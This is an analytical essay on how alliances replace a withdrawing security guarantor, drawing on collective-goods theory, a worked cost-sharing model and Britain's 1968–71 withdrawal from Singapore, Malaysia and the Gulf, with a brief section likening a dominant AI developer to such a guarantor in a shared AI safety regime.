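# Replacing a dominant security guarantor: how allies fill the gap, and what follows for a dominant AI developer

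## What a security guarantor provides, and whether a group can provide it without one

A security guarantor is the member of an alliance or other shared arrangement that supplies most of the group's protection and whose promise to act the other members rely on. The United States has been the guarantor of NATO, the alliance of North American and European states, since its founding in 1949, and has the same role in separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others. Britain was the guarantor in the Persian Gulf and much of Southeast Asia until 1971. Guarantors sometimes withdraw, though seldom all at once. They may close their bases but keep the treaty, or hint that they might not fight even though their bases remain. The other members then have to decide what to replace, what to replace it with, and who pays.

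Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether a group of states can provide security or financial stability without a dominant member. Some think one large provider is necessary, while others think a few medium-sized states can take over its role. The question also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and smaller companies may come to depend on one leading developer much as small states depend on a large ally.

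### The five functions of a guarantor

A guarantor's most visible contribution is its forces: troops, aircraft, ships, missiles and stocks of ammunition. Allies who want to replace them must recruit, buy and build, and outsiders can count the result.

Forces deter only if an adversary believes that somebody will use them, so the promise to use them is a function of its own. Extended deterrence is the attempt to discourage an attack on an ally, as opposed to an attack on oneself, by threatening a response. It works only as well as its credibility, meaning how likely the adversary thinks it is that the guarantor will carry out the threat. A president can damage credibility in one speech without moving a single soldier, and no procurement programme restores it. (Whether French and British nuclear weapons could carry such a promise for the rest of Europe is a problem with an arithmetic of its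 own.)

Command and integration let national contingents fight as one force. They include the headquarters that plan and direct operations, common procedures, and "enablers", which are supporting capabilities such as intelligence, aerial refuelling and transport. Small allies rarely own enough enablers to be useful, because the guarantor already has them and a second set seems wasteful while the guarantor stays.

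A guarantor also gives or lends its allies money to buy weapons, and pays a large share of the cost of common facilities. Funding is in principle the easiest function for others to take over, since it doesn't matter which government provides the money. But allies can buy only what is for sale, and sometimes the guarantor is the only seller.

The fifth function, holding members to the rules, is the least noticed while it works. A guarantor presses members to meet their spending targets, keeps them from fighting each other, and discourages them from acquiring nuclear weapons. It can do this because members need its troops and money. If it withdraws them, it also loses much of its influence over how members behave, whether or not it meant to.

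A guarantor can also withdraw some functions and keep others. It can stop paying but go on sharing intelligence, or remove its brigades but leave its nuclear promise formally intact. So we usually have to ask whether the allies "replaced" the guarantor separately for each function.

### Two ways to replace a function, and three measures

Substitution means that the remaining members take over a function the guarantor used to perform. They can replace it like for like, such as by buying tanker aircraft when the guarantor withdraws its own. Or they can seek the same effect by other means, such as basing their fighters closer to the front so that they need less refuelling. Like-for-like replacement is easy to check but often slow, because the guarantor built the original over decades and with a bigger budget. Other means can be faster and cheaper, but nobody can be sure before a war that they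 have the same effect.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) gave an early version of the second idea in a footnote to *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They argued that even a small army might protect a small, unaligned country that could never defeat a great power, by raising the costs and risks of an attack above what the country is worth to the attacker. They added that this seemed to be one of the arguments for the French nuclear force. A country that reasons this way needs only enough force to make an attack not worthwhile, so it does not try to match the guarantor's arsenal.

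Three measures can be used to compare cases as different as a naval base and a treaty secretariat. The first is the transition gap, which is the time between the guarantor's withdrawal of a function and the point when its replacement works. Announcing a withdrawal does not start the gap, and announcing a replacement does not end it. A guarantor that gives five years' notice may therefore leave no gap at all, while a replacement that ministers have announced but nobody has yet delivered leaves the gap open.

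The next measure is cost, which covers what the remaining members spend, what they give up to spend it, and how they divide the expense. Some of that spending would have happened anyway, and estimating how much always involves some guesswork.

The last entry is what stayed missing, including anything the allies replaced in name only. This entry is often uncertain for deterrence, because the absence of an attack may mean that the replacement worked or that no one was planning to attack.

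### Why the largest member pays the most

American officials and commentators complained in the 1960s, as they have since, that the United States carried too much of NATO's burden. Olson and Zeckhauser asked whether national interest alone could produce this imbalance, without assuming that Americans were virtuous or Europeans irresponsible. They treated an alliance's defence as a collective good, or public good, meaning that once somebody provides it, the others cannot feasibly be excluded, or one more member can benefit at little or no extra cost. In their example, once NATO had secured Germany and France against a Soviet attack, defending Belgium too cost almost nothing.

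Defence that allies supply free of charge works like a rise in income, and a government normally spends only part of a rise in income on defence. So the more its allies provide, the less it provides itself. In an alliance of two, spending settles where each country's budget is its best response to the other's. If one country wants defence much more than the other, it may end up paying for everything. Olson and Zeckhauser illustrated this with two imaginary states, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none. This example ignores the effect of income on demand. With that effect included, the small state may pay something, though still less than its proportionate share.

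The members also provide too little in total. Each member adds forces until the value to itself of one more unit equals the unit's cost, even though every other member benefits from that unit too. At the efficient total, the cost of another unit equals its combined value to all members, and no member acting for itself has a reason to go that far.

As evidence, they ranked fourteen NATO members by national product and by the share of it that each spent on defence in 1964. The United States, the largest by far, spent 9.0%, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The two rankings correlated at 0.49, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation is statistically significant, but it rests on fourteen countries, and the American figure covers the whole defence budget, including forces meant for Asia. Portugal is the clearest exception, ranking thirteenth in national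 product but second in the share spent on defence, at 7.7%.

The simple model leaves out the private benefits a country gets from its own forces. Portugal, for example, raised troops to fight an independence movement in Angola, and those troops also added to NATO's strength. When forces bring such private benefits, members maintain larger ones, and the underprovision shrinks. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who quarrel and distrust one another may field larger forces than allies in perfect harmony, even if they coordinate them less well. Later economists developed a "joint product" model, in which a single outlay yields both shared and private benefits. Sandler (1993), in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, surveyed a quarter of a century of this work and presented that model alongside the original.

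NATO members paid for common infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, by negotiated percentages. A member with a 10% share pays a tenth of each additional pipeline and gets the use of all of it, so it has much more reason to agree to a pipeline than to buy one alone. For this part of the budget the correlation reversed, to −0.54, with smaller countries devoting larger shares of their income to infrastructure than big ones did. Cost sharing does not explain the whole reversal, as Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged, because the facilities stood on continental European soil, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the host country's property. Still, the contrast within a single alliance is the article's best evidence that the way members divide a bill changes how much they are willing to buy.

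The same reasoning applies in reverse when a guarantor withdraws. Losing free defence works like losing income. The allies spend more of their own on defence, but normally not enough to restore the old total. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that in all-out war or extreme insecurity, a country may not cut its effort at all when help arrives. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength grew. This implies that such a country is already doing all it can, and cannot do more when the help stops.

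### Whether a group needs one leader

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that a group would provide too little of a shared good. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger described a worse case, in which no one provided it at all. In *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), he repeated the conclusion of his earlier book on the 1930s, that the depression that began in 1929 was so wide, deep and long because the world had no international lender of last resort, an institution that provides cash in a panic when private lenders will not. Britain was unable to fill that role after being worn out by the First World War, and the United States was unwilling to.

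Kindleberger thought a single country had to fill the role. *Hegemonic stability theory*, an empirical assessment of the idea, quotes him as saying "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer" and explains the reasoning behind this view. In a world of small and medium-sized countries, each is tempted to free-ride, enjoying the shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Because they all face this temptation, the world gets too little stability. Only a hegemon, or dominant state, has both the power and the motive to provide it on its own.

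Political scientists generalised the claim. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, described the "theory of hegemonic stability" as the view that concentration of power in one dominant state helps strong regimes to develop. A regime is a set of rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow. The standard examples come from monetary history. According to *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, proponents attributed the persistence of the gold standard to British dominance in the nineteenth century, the survival of the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates until 1971 to American power, and the instability between the wars to the lack of a dominant state. These are only three episodes, and much else changed between them.

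Kindleberger's own position was also less sweeping than the slogan. *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015) quotes him as blaming "considerable latent instability in the system" together with the absence of a stabiliser. On that account, the lack of a leader does damage when a shock arrives, and a group may go for years without noticing it. He also saw a drawback to having a leader, because market participants who feel sure of rescue protect themselves less well. There is a clear parallel with allies who let their armies run down under a guarantor's protection.

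The best-known reply came from the political scientist Robert Keohane in *After Hegemony*, published two years after his article on regimes. He accepted that a dominant state makes regimes easier to create but argued that they can last without one. Maintaining a regime is easier than founding it, so cooperation can continue in conditions that would never have produced it. His book concerned the world economy and a dominant state in relative decline. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled his 1984 premise that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules and, out of "egoism", would invest less in leadership. That describes a member that has become weaker and more selfish, not one that has left. An inherited regime also helps with some functions more than others, because procedures, staff and habits of consultation survive a departure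 fairly well, but a departing member takes its transport aircraft with it.

Keohane's reply depends on there being a regime to inherit, while Duncan Snidal's depends on how many states can act together. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) separated two versions of the theory that others had run together. In the benevolent version, the hegemon pays and everyone gains; in the coercive version, it makes the others pay. A group that loses a benevolent guarantor must therefore replace its funding, while one that loses a coercive guarantor must find another way to enforce contributions. Snidal pointed out that both versions rest on assumptions about the goods and about what other states can do together. If several of the remaining states can act jointly, they may supply the good themselves, and the hegemon's decline need not end cooperation.

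Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but they called Snidal's defence of this point ill-founded and offered a different model to support it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that several great powers can jointly act as the world's stabiliser, but only within an institutional arrangement that shapes their behaviour. Without one, members trust each other too little, have poor information, and break promises when it suits them.

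The disagreement between Kindleberger and Snidal turns partly on how much the remaining members gain from acting together, and whether each gains enough to stay in the group.

### A worked example

A simple model has one guarantor and three allies, and all four benefit from any protection that one of them buys. Each member values the total amount of protection, Q, at v × ln(Q), where ln is the natural logarithm and v measures how much that member cares about protection. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the last, about v/Q when the total is Q. A unit costs 1, whoever buys it. The guarantor's v is 10, and the allies' values are 4, 3 and 3.

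A member acting separately keeps buying while v/Q exceeds 1, so it stops when Q reaches its own v. The guarantor therefore buys 10. At that level, another unit is worth only 0.4 to the largest ally and 0.3 to each of the others, so they buy nothing. This is the same result as in the Big Atlantis example, but with three Little Atlantises. Even with the guarantor, the group has only half the efficient total of 20, which is the sum of the four members' values.

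When the guarantor leaves, the largest ally buys protection until Q = 4 and stops. The smaller two would each have stopped at 3, so they still pay nothing. Because the allies decide separately, protection falls by 60%, from 10 to 4. Yet their values add up to 10, so their joint optimum is Q = 10, the amount the guarantor used to supply, and together they can afford it.

Suppose they agree to buy 10 units together. The obvious split is in proportion to how much each values security, so they pay 4, 3 and 3. Each smaller ally would then get 3 × ln(10) − 3 = 3.91, less than the 3 × ln(4) = 4.16 it got by free riding on the largest ally's 4 units, so it refuses. If the largest ally pays 5 and the others pay 2.5 each, everyone gains.

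| Arrangement | Q | Who pays | Net value to the largest ally | Net value to a smaller ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor present | 10 | Guarantor pays 10 | 9.21 | 6.91 |
| Guarantor gone, no agreement | 4 | Largest ally pays 4 | 1.55 | 4.16 |
| Joint purchase, split 4, 3, 3 | 10 | All three allies | 5.21 | 3.91 |
| Joint purchase, split 5, 2.5, 2.5 | 10 | All three allies | 4.21 | 4.41 |
| One smaller ally defects, the other two go on | 7 | The other two pay 7 | Depends on their split | 5.84 to the defector |

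Free riding limits the bargains the allies can reach. A smaller ally will pay at most about 2.75 before free riding becomes the better choice, so the largest has to cover at least 4.5 of the 10, although its share of the total value is only 4. The disproportion Olson and Zeckhauser described, in which the largest member bears more than its share, therefore continues after the guarantor leaves, with the largest remaining ally bearing the extra burden. All the allies are also worse off than before because they now pay for something they used to get free.

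The last row of the table shows a further weakness in the agreement. Suppose one smaller ally drops out and the other two carry on, choosing the amount that is best for the pair. Their values add up to 7, so they buy 7. The defector pays nothing and enjoys protection worth 3 × ln(7) = 5.84, more than the 4.41 it had as a member. The other small ally has the same incentive. If each expects the rest to carry on, both drop out and the group is back at Q = 4.

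So each ally has to commit to paying its part only if the other two pay theirs. If one defects, the arrangement ends and the defector falls back to 4.16, which is worse than the 4.41 it gave up. *Reciprocity* (Sugden, 1984) bases a theory of voluntary contributions to public goods on the idea that people give when others do.

The condition is hard to make believable, because after a defection the two remaining allies would rather continue as a pair than let the arrangement collapse. If they buy 7 and the larger pays 5.5 of it, the larger nets 2.28, compared with 1.55 after a collapse, and the smaller nets 4.34, compared with 4.16. These two are the minimum viable group, the smallest set of members that gains by providing the good together even if nobody else contributes. This answers Kindleberger, since no single dominant state is necessary in this example. But it also weakens the threat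 that would hold all three together, because each small ally can hope that the other will be the partner. A treaty that makes payment formally conditional, or a common budget with fixed percentages like NATO's infrastructure fund, settles the decision before the temptation to defect is strongest. An existing regime helps, as Keohane would expect, because its members do not have to invent such a device in the middle of a crisis. A union, which Olson and Zeckhauser suggested for NATO's smaller members, would also help, because three allies that decide as one state have v = 10 and buy what the guarantor bought.

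These numbers illustrate the logic and are not a forecast. Real allies do not know one another's v and have an incentive to understate their own. The guarantor's exit may also frighten them, which would raise v. If each ally's v rose by half, the largest would buy 6 alone. The model also leaves out the years between a decision to buy and a force that can fight.

### Goods that do not add up

The example assumes that contributions add up, so two units from one ally and three from another make five. Economists call a good that works this way a summation good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that many important shared goods follow other rules. The group gets only the smallest individual contribution if the good is weakest-link, and only the largest if it is best-shot. Hirshleifer (1985), a short correction to the article, gives the weakest-link rule as X = min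 xᵢ, where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is what everyone receives.

A sea wall is a weakest-link good when residents of a low-lying island each build a stretch of it. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how well everyone is protected, and extra height elsewhere is wasted. The search for a vaccine is a best-shot good. If several laboratories are looking for the same vaccine, the most successful effort serves everybody, and the second best adds nothing.

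The three allies behave quite differently under these rules. Suppose protection is a sea wall and each ally pays for its own stretch. The smaller allies are willing to build to a height of 3. The largest would like 4 but gains nothing by building above its neighbours, so the group can settle at 3, close to the best joint height of 3.33. There is hardly any free riding, because an ally that builds too low floods itself. Under the best-shot rule, the efficient amount is 10, as in the original example, but only one ally should build, and the others should pay it to do so. Without such a deal, they may end up with even less than 4. If a smaller ally has already built 3 for itself, the largest would rather rely on that for free (worth 4.39 to it) than pay to build 4 (worth 1.55).

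Experiments support the general pattern. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* predicted the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. Subjects contributed in sequence under each of the three rules, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction. Laboratory participants can quickly see how a bad contribution hurts them, but governments often cannot, so the size of the effect may differ for governments even if its direction is the same.

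A guarantor's functions differ in how members' contributions combine. Money adds up, and forces roughly do too. A supreme headquarters or a satellite network is closer to a best-shot good, because the alliance needs one good one and five mediocre ones do not replace it. Kindleberger's single provider looks most plausible for these functions, and they are where a group of medium-sized states most needs to agree on who builds and who pays. Compliance with many rules is a weakest-link good. A ban on selling some dangerous material fails if one capable supplier ignores it, and restraint in developing AI may work the same way.

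With weakest-link goods, the effect of losing the guarantor depends on how it leaves. If a member moves off the island and takes its stretch of coast with it, the others are as safe as before. But if it stays and stops maintaining the wall on its stretch, everyone floods, however high the others build. The remaining members' only options are then to persuade the defector, pay it, or build a second wall behind its stretch.

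This makes some of the dispute over hegemony look less stark. Kindleberger's lender of last resort has to be big enough to stop a panic, and a few small, uncoordinated loans might not stop it at all. Snidal's group of states has the most promise where contributions add up. Writers on both sides have tended to argue about "public goods" in general, and I doubt the general question has an answer.

### Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment

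The economic models take the guarantor's decision to stay or leave as given, but its allies have to guess at it, and those guesses drive much of their behaviour before any withdrawal. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described allies as choosing between two fears, abandonment and entrapment, and credited both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981). Abandonment means that an ally leaves or fails to honour its obligation. Entrapment means that an ally drags its partner into a conflict over interests the partner does not share. Steps that reduce one fear tend to increase the other. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue similarly that firm support may encourage an ally to take risks, while holding it back may lead it to doubt the relationship and quit.

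Snyder noted that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a guarantor more bargaining power over its allies, while a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over the adversary. A guarantor that threatens to leave unless its allies pay more therefore weakens deterrence to raise their contributions. The allies may well respond with larger forces, as Olson and Zeckhauser's argument about private fears suggests. But those forces may take years to build, and in the meantime the guarantor's promise to use its own forces is less of a deterrent.

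Olson and Zeckhauser thought allies should not take such a threat very seriously. The large member values the alliance most and so loses most by withholding its contribution, and a partner that falls to the common enemy makes that enemy stronger. In their view, the small members usually had the bargaining advantage. Snyder reached a similar judgement about the Cold War for a different reason. European members depended on the United States directly for their own defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power. But in a world of two superpowers, that interest was strong enough to keep the United States in the alliance.

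Both arguments hold only while the guarantor still cares about the outcome. If its v falls because the adversary looks weaker, another region matters more, or voters have changed their minds, the threat to leave becomes believable and the guarantor may actually go. The allies' protection therefore depends on what the guarantor believes its interest is. Allies must also decide when to build a replacement. Building one early shortens the transition gap but may persuade the guarantor that it can safely leave. Waiting avoids that risk but lengthens the gap if the guarantor leaves anyway.

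### The counterpart in AI

A dominant AI developer is a company whose models lead the field clearly enough that others depend on it for access to those models, for evidence from tests that outsiders cannot run without its help, or for restraint in what it builds or releases. A shared AI safety regime is the set of commitments, tests, information sharing and rules by which several developers and states try to limit the dangers of advanced AI. It need not be a treaty, and a company can belong to part of it and ignore the rest. The guarantor's role may also be divided between a company and a government, since a government that controls access to the developer's models can withdraw that access even when the company would prefer to continue. The comparison with an alliance is imperfect because a military guarantor protects its allies mainly from somebody else, whereas a dominant developer may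 itself be a source of the danger that the regime exists to limit, and remain one after it leaves the regime.

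## Britain's withdrawal from Southeast Asia and the Gulf, 1968 to 1971

In January 1968 the British government announced that it would give up nearly all its bases "east of Suez", which to British politicians meant everywhere from the Persian Gulf to Singapore, by the end of 1971. Britain had been the security guarantor in both Southeast Asia and the Gulf. In Southeast Asia, Singapore built up its own forces, and both it and Malaysia kept looser defence ties with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. In the Gulf, Iran took over as the strongest local power, with arms from the United States. Singapore's official histories present the withdrawal as a crisis the country handled well, and its economic growth figures support that account. It is harder to judge whether the new defence arrangements worked, because nobody attacked.

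### How the date moved to 1971

Britain had planned to shrink its Far East forces before it ran short of money. From 1963 its troops helped Malaysia resist "confrontation", a guerrilla campaign that Indonesia under President Sukarno waged against the new federation. In March 1966 the Defence Secretary, Denis Healey, told Parliament that once confrontation ended, a major objective would be to cut the Far East forces to the level planned before it began. He reminded members of this in July 1967, according to Hansard, the official report of Parliament. Malaysia and Indonesia made peace in August 1966, and by March 1968 31,000 men had come home from the Far East and the Middle East (Hansard, 1968).

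In July 1967 the British government said it would leave Singapore and Malaysia by the mid-1970s. It devalued the pound in November, and Prime Minister Harold Wilson then reviewed every major field of public spending to make the devaluation work. As Hansard's *Public Expenditure* records, he told the House of Commons in January 1968 that British forces would leave Southeast Asia and the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971. In the same statement he brought back prescription charges, stopped free milk in secondary schools and put off a rise in the school leaving age. After lobbying hard in London, Singapore's leaders had persuaded the government to move the deadline from March to December 1971, according to the National Library Board's *British withdrawal from Singapore*.

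Wilson said Britain would keep no special military capability for the region, only a general capability in Europe that it could send overseas if it judged that circumstances demanded. He also cancelled an order for fifty F-111 strike aircraft and said the navy would phase out its aircraft carriers once the withdrawal was complete, so that general capability would also shrink. He expected the defence budget to fall from a planned £1,970 million in 1969–70 to between £1,600 million and £1,650 million by 1972–73, at 1964 prices, although cancellation payments would raise it in the first year.

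### What Britain had supplied

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported in a secret memorandum that October, *Singapore* (1968), that Britain had 28,800 uniformed personnel and 3,300 Gurkhas in Singapore in April 1967, on bases that covered 12% of the island. Their spending generated about 20% of GDP, counting indirect effects. The bases gave work to about 54,000 local people, in a country of 2 million where roughly a tenth of the labour force was unemployed. Singapore's government usually puts the number of jobs at 30,000 to 40,000, perhaps because the CIA's count includes domestic servants and contractors' workers.

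Britain expected to spend £70 million in foreign exchange on defence in Malaysia and Singapore in 1968–69, including £29 million on the army, £23 million on the navy and £18 million on the air force (Hansard, 1969). The Anglo-Malaysian Defence Agreement also obliged Britain to help defend Malaysia against outside attack. Singapore's own forces were almost entirely infantry. In 1965 its navy consisted of a stationary headquarters ship, one large patrol craft and a former police vessel, and it had no air force. Goh Keng Swee, the country's first defence minister, told parliament that December that without the British, any neighbour within a thousand miles could easily overrun the island (SG101, *Withdrawal of British Forces*).

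### An army that began before the deadline

Singapore started building an army as soon as it separated from Malaysia in August 1965, and its main worry was Malaysia. *Creating the Singapore Armed Forces*, an official history from Singapore's defence ministry, describes a dispute over a camp early in 1966. One of Singapore's two regular battalions was due home from fighting Indonesians in Borneo, but a Malaysian battalion occupied its camp and Malaysia refused to move it, claiming a right to station troops in Singapore. The returning soldiers had to live in tents. Britain ended the dispute by vacating another camp, which the Malaysians took. This is a small example of a guarantor keeping its allies from fighting each other, which Britain could do only because it had a spare camp.

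Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew asked India and Egypt to help build up Singapore's armed forces, and both avoided the question. He later wrote that Britain made no offer. Israel offered to help, and Israel and Singapore exchanged visits from November 1965. Goh told a New Zealand newspaper in 1969 that Israeli advisers had modelled the army and that 23 of them were then in Singapore, according to Papers Past's *Singapore’s Defence Policy*.

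Goh originally planned to have twelve regular battalions by 1969. Lee preferred a small standing army and a large trained reserve, which meant conscription. Parliament passed the law in March 1967, and the first 900 full-time conscripts reported on 17 August. Britain first announced its departure publicly on 18 July, after the law had passed, so conscription can't have been a response to either British announcement. However, Singapore's planners had assumed since 1965 that they could not count on British forces beyond 1975.

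The later announcement probably had more effect on the navy and air force, where Singapore had the most to replace. Singapore opened a naval training school in November 1968 and built a base on the island of Pulau Brani over the next three years. According to the National Archives of Singapore's *Defending Our Sovereignty*, a French-trained helicopter squadron followed in October 1969, and sixteen Strikemaster jets were ready less than three months later. The Strikemaster was a light attack aircraft developed from a trainer, so these jets were a modest substitute for what the Royal Air Force withdrew.

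### What it cost Singapore

Singapore's defence spending rose steeply, although the figures for the early years are poor. The New Zealand student newspaper *Salient* gave defence's share of the national budget but didn't name its source. The figure appeared in an unfriendly note to *Right Decision to Build up Singapore Defence Says Goh* (1975), a report of a speech by Goh. HistorySaid's *Singapore Military Spending 1970s* repeats World Bank figures for defence as a share of GDP, but only from 1970. The GDP figures come from the Singapore Department of Statistics' *Yearbook of Statistics, Singapore, 1971/72*.

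| Year | GDP (S$ million) | Growth on previous year | Defence share of budget | Defence share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 3,692 | 9.7% | 7% | no figure |
| 1968 | 4,257 | 15.3% | 16% | no figure |
| 1969 | 4,833 | 13.5% | 25% | no figure |
| 1970 | 5,675 | 17.4% | 33% | 5.4% |
| 1971 | 6,471 (preliminary) | 14.0% | no figure | 5.6% |

A third of the budget looks too high for Singapore's defence spending in 1970. Legal Wires' *Budget, Ministry of the Interior and Defence*, a summary of that year's budget debate, mentions S$320 million, apparently for defence and the police together. That is 5.6% of GDP, close to the World Bank's figure, but about a quarter of the government revenue in the yearbook. For 1967, 7% of revenue would be about S$46 million, or 1.3% of GDP. On these rough numbers, defence spending as a share of GDP roughly quadrupled between 1967 and 1970.

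Goh said in 1975 that Singapore had paid for all this without additional taxes, because revenue had grown even faster than the economy. Conscription was the heavier burden, since every young man now had to serve for up to two and a half years.

The government also had to replace the British as employers. In 1968 it planned US$312 million of extra spending over the transition, on defence and on public works brought forward from later in the 1970s. It meant to raise the money from local taxes and borrowing ($114 million), foreign aid ($93 million), its reserves ($56 million) and foreign lenders ($49 million). Britain alone then promised $120 million over five years, three-quarters of it as an interest-free loan, and also handed over key assets free of charge.

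A new Bases Economic Conversion Department took charge of the land and buildings. The naval dockyard was to become a commercial ship-repair yard at the end of 1968, three years before the withdrawal deadline. It offered jobs to 3,000 of its 5,000 skilled and semi-skilled workers. American and Australian investors asked about turning the airfields into aircraft repair centres.

Some former base workers did not share in the recovery. About a quarter of the workforce were Indians and Malays without Singapore citizenship, and the two governments agreed to dismiss them first and encourage them to leave. Britain paid compensation into a fund for each worker who lost a job. Citizens could eventually draw the whole sum, but non-citizens got only two-thirds unless they left Singapore permanently.

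The CIA had expected Singapore's economy to grow by 8% or more a year. GDP rose by 75% between 1967 and 1971, while consumer prices rose by less than 3%. Converting the bases can explain only part of this growth, because the economy was already growing at about 9% a year, tourism was booming, and foreign manufacturers were arriving. South Vietnam, which was fighting a war with American support, took 8% of Singapore's exports in 1967.

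Malaysia had the same guarantor and reacted differently. Its military spending fell from 4.73% of GDP in 1966 to 3.92% in 1969, according to World Bank figures in HistorySaid's *Malaysia Military Spending 1960s*. This suggests that the government did not expect to face a strong enemy alone within two years. It may have hoped that Britain would change its mind, and Britain partly did.

### The Five Power Defence Arrangements

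A Conservative government took office in Britain in June 1970 and decided to keep a small force in Southeast Asia. According to the catalogue entry for *Five Power (UK, Australia, Malaysia, New Zealand and Singapore) Defence talks* (1970), a British file in the National Archives of Singapore, Malaysia was disappointed by the force's size, and the policy would encourage Australia and New Zealand to do more. In April 1971 ministers of the five countries met in London and agreed on the Five Power Defence Arrangements, which replaced the Anglo-Malaysian agreement on 1 November.

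The communiqué, which Hansard (1971) prints in full, contains a single obligation for a crisis. If anyone organises or supports an external armed attack on Malaysia or Singapore, or threatens one, the five governments will "immediately consult together for the purpose of deciding what measures should be taken", whether "jointly or separately". A threat is enough to trigger this duty, but a government that attends the consultation and decides to do nothing has fulfilled it. In Glenn Snyder's terms, the three outside powers protected themselves against entrapment, and Malaysia and Singapore accepted a greater risk of abandonment.

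The air defence system had more substance. It began on 1 September 1971, two months before the old treaty lapsed. Singapore's main island is about 26 miles long, and a jet at 600 miles an hour crosses it in under three minutes, so its defenders need warning from radar on Malaysian soil and room to intercept over Malaysia or the sea. Neither country could defend its airspace well without the other, but they did not trust each other. The communiqué described their defence as "indivisible" and put one commander in charge of the joint system. An Air Defence Council, with one senior representative from each of the five countries, directed him on organisation, training and readiness. The commander was an Australian officer at Butterworth in Malaysia, where Australia already kept fighters. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia would have accepted a commander from the other, but both could put aircraft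 and radars under an outsider.

A second body, the Joint Consultative Council, brought senior officials from the five countries together regularly. For Singapore, these meetings may have mattered as much as the aircraft. An attack by Malaysia would count as an external attack on Singapore. The communiqué has no special rule for that case, so Malaysia would be one of the governments consulting about its own attack. But Malaysian and Singaporean officials now had ongoing reasons to meet, with officials from the three other countries present.

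British, Australian and New Zealand forces in the area formed a joint force, ANZUK, under an integrated command led by a two-star officer, according to Hansard's *Far East Combined Forces*. Labor won the Australian election of December 1972 and brought Australia's infantry battalion home. In Britain, Labour returned to office in 1974, opened a new defence review and decided to withdraw most of its remaining forces. The three governments disbanded ANZUK at the start of 1975, after about three years, though New Zealand kept its troops in Singapore until 1989.

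The Arrangements did not prevent any member from withdrawing its forces. The five had promised to co-operate "in accordance with their respective policies", and the communiqué did not specify the size of any contingent or how long it should stay. *Far East Defence Commitments*, a British official brief for the 1974 review, describes Britain's commitment to its four partners as a duty to consult, and mentions a similar promise to Brunei. No member had made its contribution conditional on the others', which is what holds a small group together in the theory of collective goods. With no visible enemy, each had little to lose by withdrawing.

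The promise to consult was still in place half a century after the troops left. The five defence ministers reaffirmed it in October 2021, according to MINDEF's *Joint Declaration of the 11th FPDA Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2021).

### The Gulf

Britain protected Bahrain, Qatar and seven smaller emirates under old treaties and had a modest garrison there. Early in 1968, Gulf rulers offered to pay for the garrison to stay. A Conservative MP, Sir Tufton Beamish, asked Healey why he would not accept "this most generous offer", since the government was leaving only to save foreign currency. Healey replied that the aim was to cut public spending as a whole (Hansard, 1968). He argued that the full cost of a presence in the Gulf had to include the forces elsewhere that might need to support it.

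This was a fair point about garrisons. A few thousand soldiers deter mainly because others can reinforce them, and the rulers were not offering to pay for aircraft carriers and a transport fleet. Their offer might still have covered a garrison for a few more years, while Britain had the carriers, but Healey didn't want to provide one for payment.

The rulers of nine Gulf states began negotiating a union in 1968, but Bahrain and Qatar chose separate independence in 1971. Six of the others formed the United Arab Emirates on 2 December that year, and Ras al-Khaimah joined the following February. Oil made some of these states rich, but they had small populations and hardly any armed forces.

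Iran was much larger, and its shah had claims in the Gulf. He gave up his claim to Bahrain after the United Nations found that its people wanted independence, but he kept his claim to three small islands near the mouth of the Gulf. On 30 November 1971 Iranian troops landed on one of them, Abu Musa, under an agreement with the ruler of Sharjah, and took the other two, the Tunbs, by force. The Tunbs belonged to Ras al-Khaimah, which Britain was still bound by treaty to protect for one more day, but Britain did not intervene. According to the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's catalogue entry for a British file, *Political relations between Gulf States and USA*, a senior American official had hoped Britain would allow an Iranian civilian presence on the islands before it left.

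Before Britain left the Gulf, the United States had decided to rely on Iran and Saudi Arabia. In 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, summarised five options in his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He rejected taking over Britain's role as protector and forming a regional security pact as impractical. He proposed combining the other three options by promoting cooperation between Iran and Saudi Arabia, recognising that Iran was the stronger of the two, and building relations with the new small states. Nixon approved the plan, which also kept the American naval force of two destroyers and a converted seaplane tender at Bahrain.

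The shah took a similar view. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he told the American Secretary of State in October 1969 that Iran and Saudi Arabia should guarantee the Gulf's security together, but that the Saudis were militarily weak and unstable at home. In practice, Iran became the local guarantor, and a larger guarantor outside the region supplied it.

This was quick and cost the United States very little, but it ended American restraint in selling arms to Iran. Through the 1960s the United States had limited these sales, partly because it feared the shah would spend too much on weapons and too little on his people, and it had coordinated with Britain and France to limit sales in the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft (2022), an American foreign policy magazine, recounts that Nixon ordered an end to this policy after meeting the shah in May 1972. American agreements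 to sell Iran arms, military services and construction grew twenty-three-fold between 1970 and 1974. A supplier that depends on one buyer to keep order cannot easily refuse to sell to it. The arrangement collapsed when the 1979 revolution overthrew the shah, and over the next decade the United States took on the direct military role that Kissinger had ruled out.

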